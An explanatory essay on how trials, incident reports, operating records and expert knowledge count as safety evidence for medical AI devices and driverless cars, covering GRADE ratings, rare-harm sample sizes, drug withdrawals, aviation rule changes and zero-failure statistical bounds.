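# Operating Experience, Incident Reports and Practitioner Knowledge as Safety Evidence for AI in Medicine and Transport

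## Why controlled trials leave safety questions open

Operating experience, incident reports and practitioner knowledge are safety evidence from the use of a technology outside experiments. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have learned from such evidence for decades. It now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which read medical scans, advise clinicians and drive cars on public roads. Researchers have tested few of these systems in experiments that measured harm to people.

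An AI medical device is software, sold alone or inside a machine such as a scanner, that uses AI for a medical purpose. A typical one marks a suspected bleed on a brain scan so that a radiologist looks at the scan sooner. Clinical decision support advises a clinician about a particular patient. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes one such tool, which Penda Health, a private clinic chain in Kenya, has built into its electronic records. The clinician presses a button and picks one of four prompts, and the software sends parts of the patient's record to a large language model (a program that generates text, like those behind chatbots). The model returns comments on possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. A driverless car carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its makers define its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions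 (places, roads, weather) they intend it for. The counterpart for a medical device is the patients and equipment its makers designed it for.

Operating experience is the record of what a system did in real use, with or without failures, such as the miles a fleet drove or the scans a hospital ran through its software. Makers sometimes cite this record in a proven-in-use argument, claiming that a system is reliable enough because it has already run long enough without dangerous failure. An incident report is an account of a harm, a malfunction or a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) from a maker, operator, user or witness. Safety staff search these reports for a signal, a pattern that suggests a hazard and calls for investigation. To turn a count of reports into a rate, analysts also need a figure for exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred,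 and some allowance for underreporting, the share of real events that never reach the database. Practitioner knowledge is what people learn from working with or around a system, such as a nurse's knowledge of which alarm her colleagues have stopped answering. It includes things they cannot fully put into words.

Medicine has usually ranked operating experience, incident reports and practitioner knowledge low as evidence. An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of evidence by how far readers should trust them, commonly with trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. GRADE, the most widely used system in medicine for rating the certainty of a body of evidence, also starts trials at a higher rating. Engineers who must defend a system before a regulator more often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

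### How a controlled trial works

A controlled trial assigns people or sites to use a system or not, usually at random, and compares the outcomes. Suppose a hospital buys software that predicts cardiac arrest and lets each ward decide whether to use it. If fewer patients die on the wards that use it, the software may have prevented deaths, or those wards may have had keener staff and healthier patients. Assigning enough wards by coin toss makes the second explanation unlikely, because the two groups will resemble each other in patients' age and illness, in staffing, and in factors nobody thought to record.

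*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used guideline for reporting trials, describes two precautions on which the protection depends. The sequence of assignments must be unpredictable, and the person enrolling patients must not know which group comes next. Otherwise a doctor could delay enrolling a frail patient until the next assignment was to the group the doctor preferred. Chance can still leave the groups unequal, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

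In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities to work with or without advice from a language model. They enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher), so the result is compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a slight harm. The trial's reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the tool. Few medical AI systems have better evidence on harms common enough to appear within two weeks.

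### Rare harms

The same trial could reveal little about a harm that strikes one patient in 10,000. Take a serious harm with that risk under ordinary care, and suppose that an AI system doubles the risk to 2 in 10,000. Trial designers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. A standard approximation for the number of patients in each group is then:

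n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, n is about 235,000 per group, or 470,000 patients in all. About 24 patients in one group and 47 in the other would suffer the harm. The number of patients is large because the formula divides by the square of the tiny difference between the risks. If the AI raised the risk by only half, to 1.5 in 10,000, each group would need nearly 800,000 patients. Randomising clinicians or clinics instead of patients usually increases the number further, because patients of the same clinic tend to resemble one another.

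If the Kenyan tool caused a fatal error in one patient in 10,000, there would have been about a 63% chance that a group of 4,693 patients contained no cases. Most trials are far smaller. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found 73 randomised trials of text- and image-generating AI for medical purposes, with a median of 100 participants. Road deaths are rarer than one in 10,000 journeys, so a trial that randomly assigned journeys to human-driven or driverless cars would need many millions of journeys to compare deaths.

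*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* states that randomised trials usually lack the power and follow-up to estimate harms adequately, though analysts can pool several trials if each reports its harms well. It cites the Women's Health Initiative trials as an exception, since they yielded important data on the cardiovascular risks of hormone therapy. That harm was easier to find, however, because heart disease is common among older women.

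A trial can be too short, as well as too small, to reveal a defect. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 43 of 903 AI devices, at a median of 458 days after approval. A recall need not mean that anyone was harmed, but a defect that takes more than a year to surface will not show up in a trial with two weeks of follow-up.

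Many researchers also do not look for harm systematically. The review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found that only 2 of 11 studies had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and none reported how often clinicians overrode the AI. A trial can also draw on practitioner knowledge to notice harms that its planned measurements would miss. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes the protocol for a trial in four hospitals whose staff already hold regular conferences on deaths and cardiac arrests. Anyone at a conference who suspects that the software contributed to a case can call the chair of the trial's safety board at any time.

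### Changing software, different sites

Software may change during a trial, unlike a drug's formula. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers describe certain updates in advance and then make them without a new application. Most makers of AI devices do not use this option, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

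For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who run trials of language models, out of 53 approached. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered 16 studies in biosecurity, software, medicine and other fields. One specialist described a model that began to refuse requests it had earlier carried out, after an unannounced update, so that a three-month study would end up "comparing apples and oranges". If both versions are in use at once and one set of participants has more of the newer one, the comparison may be biased. If everyone in the AI group switches together, the comparison may still be valid, but it then measures the effect of a product that changed during the study.

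Freezing the software is the obvious remedy, and Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They note that earlier reporting standards for medical AI trials assumed that the intervention would not change. But a trial of frozen software may produce a clear result for a version that nobody uses by the time of publication. Readers often cannot tell which version was tested. Ko and colleagues found full details of the AI version in only 17 of 74 trial reports.

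The specialists also described problems involving the people in their trials. Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations can affect the results. People in the control group can use a similar chatbot on their own, whereas patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug themselves. Participants' skill can also change, and one interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first but do much better after six months of learning about it. These accounts come from a small, mostly US-based group with only one member from an AI company. Their trials concerned language models, so the problems apply unevenly to other systems. For example, a clinician in a control group can consult a chatbot on a phone but would struggle to obtain another hospital's scan-reading software.

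Differences between sites affect every kind of system. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give the example of a detection threshold that finds more disease but worsens care, because the extra referrals exceed what local specialists can handle and waiting times grow. The same software could help at a hospital with spare appointments. They also cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as alerts were repeated, an effect that a short trial with new users would understate. For driverless cars, sites differ in streets, weather and the habits of other drivers.

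### How many medical AI devices have had a trial

All these limits concern systems that have been tested in trials. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, aimed to count the trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and maker names combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also took trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries of the devices and searched PubMed for papers that cited them.

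Researchers could link 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, in which the measurements are planned before the data are collected. Twelve had posted results in the trial registry, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Three (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was something that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or loss of function. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure of health, and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices, and the search found three trials in that field.

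The method probably undercounts trials. Some FDA summaries were not accessible in full, makers may hold unpublished studies, and the team did not search systematically for unregistered ones. A trial that recorded deaths as a secondary outcome would not count among the three. But the 34 "prospective trials" include 4 that the team itself coded as retrospective, and many of the rest were observational studies without random assignment. In a separate count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found a randomised trial in the FDA summaries of six. The exact figures are uncertain, but evidence from trials with patient outcomes is clearly scarce.

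Regulation explains much of the scarcity of trials. Most AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), where the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and does not have to run a new trial. A device is not dangerous just because it lacks a trial, and a trial with deaths as its outcome would be excessive for software that only measures the width of a blood vessel. Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not compare AI devices with devices that contain no AI, so their count cannot show that AI is a special case.

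### Five safety claims

People who say that a system is "safe" or "unsafe" may be making any of five claims, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest safety claim is that a failure can happen, and one well-documented case is enough to establish it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a set of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning, 16% of which described actual harm. These reports show that patients have been harmed in events involving the devices. They can't be used to calculate how often this happens, because nobody recorded how many times clinicians used the devices without incident.

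Estimating how often a failure happens requires knowing how many cases it could have happened in. In an earlier study of 16 Kenyan clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers examined 1,469 patient encounters and found actively harmful advice from the language model in 115 of them (7.8%), according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin. This is the rate of harmful advice, and the rate of injury could be much lower because clinicians can reject advice. Of the harmful recommendations, 67 reached the final notes.

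Whether a system is safer than the alternative depends on what would have happened without it. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues addressed this question for treatment failure by comparing clinicians who had the AI with similar clinicians who did not. A crash rate for driverless cars doesn't show whether they are safer until someone compares it with the rate for human drivers in similar conditions.

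Showing that an AI system caused harm is harder than showing that harm occurred while it was in use. After an injury, the fault may lie in the AI, the scanner, the data link or the way staff used the output. Incident reports seldom separate these causes, but experiments sometimes can. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which AI advice with a deliberate, systematic bias lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Pictures explaining the AI's reasoning gave no significant protection. The clinicians were judging written cases, so the study shows one way AI can cause errors but not how many patients it has harmed.

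The last claim is that a fix worked. In another study they cite, software that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients lost accuracy over time, and updating the model could improve its performance. Better predictions are a reason to expect fewer injuries, but confirming this requires outcomes from patients treated after the update. When a failure is rare, this can take years. If a driverless car has made a particular dangerous mistake once in two years, its operator would probably go six months without seeing it again even if a software patch had not fixed it.

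## How evidence hierarchies rank experience and expert opinion

Medicine's low ranking of experience grew out of objections to authority. *Expertise in evidence-based medicine* (Wieten, 2018) collects recollections from several founders of evidence-based medicine, the movement that spread the ranking. They remembered teachers who expected students to take their word. Brian Haynes asked a lecturer for the evidence behind a Freudian idea about mental illness. The lecturer replied that his job was to pass on the content, not defend it, and admitted that he did not believe it himself. David Sackett asked why women with severe pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, received morphine until they took fewer than 12 breaths a minute.

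In 1971, the British doctor Archie Cochrane tested his colleagues' attitude to evidence by showing cardiologists the results of a trial with the two groups swapped. The swapped results showed heart attack patients doing better in hospital than at home, and the cardiologists told him the trial was unethical and must stop. When he revealed that the patients at home had done better, nobody called for coronary care units to close. Kucharski retells the story in *Do we need more 'aluminium-standard' evidence?* and adds that the comparison would have a different result today.

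In 1979 a Canadian task force on health check-ups ranked randomised trials as level I evidence, studies that compare groups without random assignment as level II, and expert opinion as level III. The level directly determined the strength of a recommendation. In *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (2004), the GRADE Working Group called this scheme too simple because it gave no guidance on small, badly designed trials or on trials that contradicted each other.

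In 1992, the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group published the movement's founding statement, *Evidence-Based Medicine*, which announced a new way of teaching doctors. The group played down intuition, "unsystematic clinical experience" and reasoning from the biology of disease as sufficient grounds for a decision. *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence‐based medicine* (2018) points out that the group still accepted that doctors need experience and judgement, but thought these were open to bias when used alone. Many readers know only the pyramid-shaped hierarchy that textbooks later drew.

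### How GRADE works

GRADE, which an international group began to develop in 2000, replaced the fixed pyramid with a starting point and a series of adjustments. Raters begin with a question that specifies the patients, the treatment or device, the comparison and the outcome. They then collect all the studies and rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, a guidance paper from the group, defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a given range.

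In GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low. Observational studies start lower because people who receive a treatment differ from those who do not, and statistical adjustment may not remove this confounding. Raters who use ROBINS-I, a detailed checklist for bias, may instead start observational studies at high and then deduct for confounding. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), writing about a simplified version of GRADE in *Core GRADE 4*, expect both approaches to give the same final rating.

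Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, list five reasons to rate down, each of which can cost one or two levels:

- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, for example when the people judging outcomes knew which patients had the treatment.
- Inconsistency: studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies concern different patients, a different version of the treatment, or a stand-in for the outcome that patients care about.
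- Imprecision: there were too few patients or events to narrow down the effect.
- Publication bias: unfavourable results probably stayed unpublished.

Publication bias can badly distort the record of trials too. Guyatt and colleagues cite a review of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published with their results presented as positive.

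A trial of medical AI can therefore start with a high rating and end with a much lower one. Most of the trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to AI devices relied on indirect measures of health, and the handbook's general advice is to lower the rating by one or two levels for that. Ratings can also differ between outcomes of the same trial. The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues might get a moderate rating for treatment failure within two weeks. But it was so small that even a low rating would be too high for an error that kills one patient in 10,000.

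Guyatt and colleagues advise raters to consider raising the rating of evidence from observational studies by one level if the treated group's risk is more than twice or less than half that of the comparison group, and by two levels if it is more than five times or less than a fifth. Confounding rarely produces differences that large. For instance, babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the rating one level. Raters should consider an increase only if they have not already lowered the rating for bias.

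Another reason to rate evidence up is a gradient, in which larger doses go with larger effects. A gradient can mislead, however. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause. The handbook gives one more reason to rate up, which is that the likely confounding would have hidden the effect. If hospitals used an AI system mainly on their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the others, the difference in illness could not explain the benefit.

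### Expert opinion and expert evidence

GRADE has no separate level for expert opinion. The handbook describes expert opinion as an interpretation of evidence, which may range from a few patients in the expert's own practice to a systematic review of trials. Raters should identify the evidence the expert is interpreting and rate that evidence.

Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, use a surgeon's statements to illustrate the difference between evidence and opinion. The surgeon's report that none of 100 patients operated on for prostate cancer died of it is evidence, while "prostatectomy is effective" is an opinion. Similarly, a radiologist who reports that software missed three bleeds on scans blurred by movement is giving evidence. If she adds that the software is unsafe for restless patients, she is giving an opinion, and colleagues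 can accept the three cases without accepting that opinion.

Guideline writers can collect experts' observations systematically. For a guideline on a rare and severe clotting disorder, Schünemann and his colleagues sent experts a structured form that asked how many patients they had seen and how large the treatments' effects had been. They pooled the answers and rated them as they would a case series, at very low certainty. They still thought this better than having each clinician rely on memories of even fewer patients. Experts' observations are more reliable in some conditions, for instance where the experts soon learn whether they were right.

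### Rare harms in the Oxford table

In 2011, the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford published a table that ranks evidence separately for questions about benefit, common harms and rare harms. For treatment benefit, the table follows the usual order, from systematic reviews of trials at level 1 to reasoning from mechanisms at level 5. For harms, level 3 also includes post-marketing surveillance, the tracking of patients after a product goes on sale. Case series are at level 4.

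One departure is that systematic reviews of nested case-control studies share level 1 with reviews of trials, but only in the row for common harms. In a nested case-control study, researchers follow a large group of patients, pick out everyone who suffered the harm, and compare their histories with those of a sample who did not. If a harm affects one patient in 10,000, a database of a million patients contains about 100 cases. Researchers can compare these with 400 other patients and examine 500 records instead of a million. Even so, the table gives less weight to evidence from experience than its separate rows suggest. The row for rare harms keeps trials at the top, much as the row for benefit does, although trials are least able to detect rare harms.

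### Rating a series of AI incident reports

Suppose that over 18 months, nine hospitals file twelve reports about software that looks for bleeding on brain scans and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologists' queue. In each case the software missed a bleed, the scan stayed in the queue, and the patient deteriorated. Four patients died. The question for GRADE is whether patients are more likely to die or suffer serious disability when a hospital uses the software than when radiologists read scans in order of arrival.

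| Step | What the reports contain | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Case reports, with no random assignment | Low |
| Risk of bias | No comparable patients at hospitals without the software | Very low |
| Inconsistency | No estimates of effect to compare | Very low |
| Indirectness | Five reports concern a version no longer in use | Very low |
| Imprecision | Twelve events and no count of scans | Very low |
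| Publication bias | Staff chose which events to report | Very low |
| Reasons to rate up | No way to calculate a ratio of risks | Very low |

GRADEpro's *GRADEing outcomes step-by-step*, the help pages for the GRADE method's software, lists case reports among the study types that start at low certainty. One downgrade takes them to very low. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's medical research council, confirms that certainty cannot fall any further, so the remaining faults make no difference. Twelve careful reports and twelve careless ones would therefore get the same rating.

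The rating applies to the comparison in the question, not to whether the twelve events happened. A hospital could be certain that the software missed a bleed on a particular day and still have almost no idea whether it causes more deaths than it prevents, because it may also have moved hundreds of other patients up the queue in time for treatment. Of the five safety claims, the reports establish only that the failure can happen.

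Guyatt and colleagues allow a much higher rating for evidence without a comparison group when only treated people can suffer the harm. In a database of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Perforations almost never happen on their own, so a comparison group would have added little, and the study's estimate was as trustworthy as one from a rigorous trial.

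Suppose the scan software sometimes attaches its result to the wrong patient's record, an error that cannot occur without the software. If a hospital checks all 60,000 scans it processed and finds six such errors, the rate is one per 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.2 per 10,000. That could be strong evidence of how often the error occurs, but only because the hospital checked every scan. Six voluntary reports would not be strong evidence of the rate. The exception does not cover missed bleeds, because radiologists miss bleeds and patients die of them even when no software is used.

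### Discovery and decisive single cases

The Dutch epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke objected to using a single ranking both for evaluating treatments and for discovery and explanation. In *Observational research, randomised trials, and two views of medical science* (2008), he proposed one hierarchy for evaluating the intended effects of treatments, with trials at the top, and another for discovery and explanation, with the order reversed. Case reports rank highest in the second because a surprising observation can reveal something nobody thought to test, whereas a trial's designers must choose what to measure before they start.

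GRADE's defenders can accept Vandenbroucke's objection, since GRADE does not rate how promising a lead is. The objection applies to readers who treat "very low certainty" as a reason not to investigate. Many leads turn out to be false, so they still need evaluation. But a hospital that follows up a false lead about its scan software loses some staff time, whereas patients may die if it ignores a true one.

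In *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (2006), Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben argued that some single cases establish causation without later study, because physical evidence rules out other explanations. If a surgeon removes a kidney stone and chemists find that it consists of a drug the patient was taking, the drug formed the stone. An injury in the exact place where a tablet lodged in the gullet is similarly convincing, as is an infection whose germ is also found in the product the patient received.

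The argument holds for the cases it covers, and software can leave comparable traces, such as a log showing that the program wrote one patient's result into another's record and that no person touched the file. The twelve missed bleeds are harder to judge, because a log can prove that the software failed to flag a scan but not whether the patient would have lived had a radiologist read it an hour earlier. Most incident reports resemble the missed bleeds, so assessors use causality scales that score clues such as timing. Even a decisive case does not show how often the harm occurs.

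### Large effects, other places and mechanisms

Some effects are too large for bias to explain. Paul Glasziou and colleagues argued in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007) that the size of an effect should be judged against the normal course of the illness. Observers need no control group when a stable condition suddenly improves after treatment. They suggested that confounding alone is very unlikely to produce a ratio of ten or more between treated and untreated patients. GRADE now includes much of this argument but sets a lower threshold, a ratio of five, for raising the evidence rating by two levels. Guyatt and colleagues list treatments so effective that nobody thought a formal study worthwhile, including adrenaline for anaphylactic shock and insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

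This helps little with the AI harms that people worry about most. If software doubled the risk of a rare death, as in the calculation of trial sizes above, the ratio would be exactly two, just too low to qualify for even one extra level. Large ratios are more likely for strange errors that people rarely or never make.

The philosophers John Worrall and Nancy Cartwright questioned the place of randomized trials at the top of the ranking. Worrall argued in *What evidence in evidence-based medicine?* (2002) that random assignment does not guarantee balanced groups in any particular trial. He is right, but statisticians can allow for chance imbalances, while they cannot allow for unknown differences between patients whose doctors chose their treatment.

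Cartwright's objection, made in *Are RCTs the gold standard?* (2007), is harder to answer. She argued that a good trial proves that something worked for the people in it but does not by itself show that it will work elsewhere. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie discussed a project that taught mothers in Bangladesh how to feed their children, following an apparent success in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The Bangladeshi project disappointed, partly because in many households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law controlled the food. GRADE lets raters deduct levels for indirectness when places differ, but they must first know which differences matter. People who work in a place often know this. A ward manager, for example, knows whether local specialists can take extra referrals.

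Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed another correction in *Interpreting causality in the health sciences* (2007). They argued that to establish a cause, researchers typically need evidence that it makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism connecting the two. GRADE has no starting level for evidence of mechanism, and the Oxford table ranks reasoning from mechanisms last. However, strictly requiring evidence of mechanism can delay a life-saving change. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis sharply reduced deaths in a Vienna maternity ward by making doctors disinfect their hands, but many colleagues rejected his finding, partly because he could not explain it in terms they accepted.

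Mechanisms are still valuable for incident reports, because the reports usually lack a comparison. Engineers may not be able to explain why a neural network missed a bleed, but they may be able to trace what happened next, including the missing alert, the scan's place in the queue and when a radiologist opened it. That can show where to intervene even if the failure rate is not yet known.

### Where expertise fits

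Wieten argues that evidence-based medicine never settled what expertise is. The pyramid that followed the 1992 paper places expertise at the bottom, as the lowest kind of evidence. A diagram from the later 1990s shows it as one of three overlapping circles, beside research evidence and patients' values. In a 2002 version, expertise surrounds the other circles, because clinicians use it to weigh research, the patient's condition and the patient's wishes against one another. Wieten finds expertise treated both as a way to weigh evidence and as weak evidence in GRADE, whose developers wrote in 2004 that all evidence requires judgement and that experts' reports of their experience are very low-quality evidence.

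Experts can both report observations and judge evidence, as long as raters keep the two roles separate. A nurse's report that colleagues ignore a certain alarm is an observation to check, while her advice on which of two trials better matches her ward is a judgement about evidence. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman's forms cover the observation. Wieten is right that GRADE is less useful for the judgement, because it doesn't explain what good expertise looks like or how to recognise it.

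### Trials that overturned experience

In *Evidence based medicine*, Sackett and colleagues (1996) told early critics that they did not want "cookbook" medicine. They wrote that doctors should combine the best outside evidence with their own expertise and the patient's choice. GRADE separates the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation, so panels can, and often do, make strong recommendations on weak evidence. *Guideline-based quality indicators* (2019) reports that over 40% of the strong recommendations in a set of German guidelines rested only on the opinion of the experts who wrote them.

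The best argument from defenders of evidence hierarchies is that doctors have confidently used treatments that proved harmful. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that predict sudden death, and doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the beats. The mechanism was plausible, and doctors could see on a monitor that the extra beats were suppressed. When American researchers compared two of these drugs with placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The Women's Health Initiative trials likewise contradicted observational studies that had suggested hormone therapy protected the heart.

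Clinicians had little chance of noticing the heart drugs' harm in their own practice, because patients who have had a heart attack sometimes die suddenly anyway. They can more easily recognize a harm that looks unlike the illness, such as a bowel perforation the day after a colonoscopy. Missed bleeds and late diagnoses already happen in ordinary practice, so staff may overlook an increase in them.

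Observational studies, as well as trials, can correct experience. For decades, experts advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and observational studies exposed the danger. No ethics committee would now approve a trial of front sleeping. Kucharski warns that people can abuse evidence standards by demanding trials for policies they oppose while accepting anecdotes for those they favour. A manufacturer could similarly dismiss every incident report about its product as very low certainty evidence, and the label would be technically correct.

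### Drugs withdrawn on case reports

Drug regulators have long acted on evidence from the bottom of the hierarchy. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' records, reference books and journals for medicines that regulators or makers withdrew because of suspected harm, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For each medicine, they recorded the highest Oxford level of evidence available before the first withdrawal.

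Case reports were the best evidence for 330 of the 462 withdrawn products (71%), randomised trials for 27, and systematic reviews for six. The share relying on case reports fell from 85% of products launched in the 1950s to 64% of those launched in the 1990s and 35% (9 of 26) of those launched from 2000 to 2008. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal, and deaths contributed to 114 withdrawals.

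The study shows that regulators often accept case reports as sufficient grounds for withdrawing a drug, but it does not show that those withdrawals were justified. Onakpoya and colleagues did not test whether each drug caused the harm, and researchers have little reason to find out once a drug has been withdrawn. They also did not count the drugs that stayed on sale despite similar reports. Countries often disagreed, with 179 products withdrawn in only one country and just 43 withdrawn worldwide. Withdrawal was also slow, taking a median of six years from the first published report, or three years for drugs launched after 1960.

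Acting on such weak evidence can still be reasonable. If patients have a good alternative, wrongly withdrawing a drug does them little harm, while wrongly keeping it may kill some of them. Withdrawal is harder to justify when the product has no good substitute. Switching off the scan software after twelve reports would return every patient to the old queue, including those whose bleeds the software would have caught.

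### Rule changes after air accidents

Aviation regulators change rules after investigating single accidents, without waiting for a controlled trial. Investigators have flight recorders, wreckage and full design documents. Because aircraft of the same model share a design, a fault that investigators can trace in one is likely to exist in the rest.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, involved flight control software that pushed the nose down on false data from a single sensor. Regulators grounded the model worldwide within days of the second crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act. The crashes showed that the design was dangerous without a control group. But after the first crash the FAA had only issued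 instructions to pilots, even though its own analysis in December 2018 estimated about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The FAA knew the failure could recur and had estimated how often, but it misjudged whether the instructions would prevent another crash before the software was fixed.

Rules made after an accident can also fail to address its cause. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, Congress passed a law under which airline co-pilots generally need 1,500 hours of flying, up from 250. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, and investigators blamed the captain for responding wrongly to a stall warning. Investigations are far better at establishing what happened on one flight than at predicting how a new rule will affect thousands of flights.

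### Current standards for medical AI

Health agencies now ask for real-world data on AI but do not rank it equal to trials. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, extended its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* to AI in 2022. Under the framework, makers of higher-risk products, such as software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment, should provide studies of effectiveness and real-world evidence that the benefits occur in practice. They should also agree a plan for tracking use and performance over time, which matters for software that changes after approval.

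In its separate *Real-world evidence framework*, published the same year, NICE prefers randomised trials for estimating treatment effects and accepts well-designed observational studies where trials are missing or do not fit the patients in question. Operating data therefore has a formal role in assessing medical AI, mainly to check whether trial results hold in ordinary use. A collection of incident reports would still count as weak evidence of a product's overall effect, even if it proved a particular fault.

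## What a record of operation without failure can show

A record without failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and the limit falls as exposure grows. A hospital that checks 60,000 scans and finds six results attached to the wrong patients can estimate the error rate directly. If it finds none, the rate could still be above zero, but it is very unlikely to be as high as one in 1,000, which would produce about 60 errors on average.

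### The zero-failure bound

Assume that failures occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per unit of exposure. The number of failures in n units then follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k failures is:

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k ÷ k!

With k = 0, this is simply e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

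e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

For the hospital, the limit is 3 in 60,000, or one error in 20,000 scans. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% means that software with an error rate above one in 20,000 would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below that limit also depends on how good the software was likely to be before anyone tested it, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

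### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The same test takes 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, because these are more common than deaths.

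One death raises the requirement considerably. The upper limit is now the rate at which the chance of seeing no more than one death is 5%. Writing m for λn, the expected number of deaths, the condition is:

P(0) + P(1) = e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is m = 4.74, and dividing by the human death rate gives about 435 million miles. A second death would raise that to about 578 million. The formula assumes deaths are independent, which is not quite true because one crash can kill several people.

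Passing this test would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars really caused 20% fewer deaths, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. For a 5% reduction, they would need to drive 215 billion miles. The human death rate used for comparison also changes. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and has since fallen.

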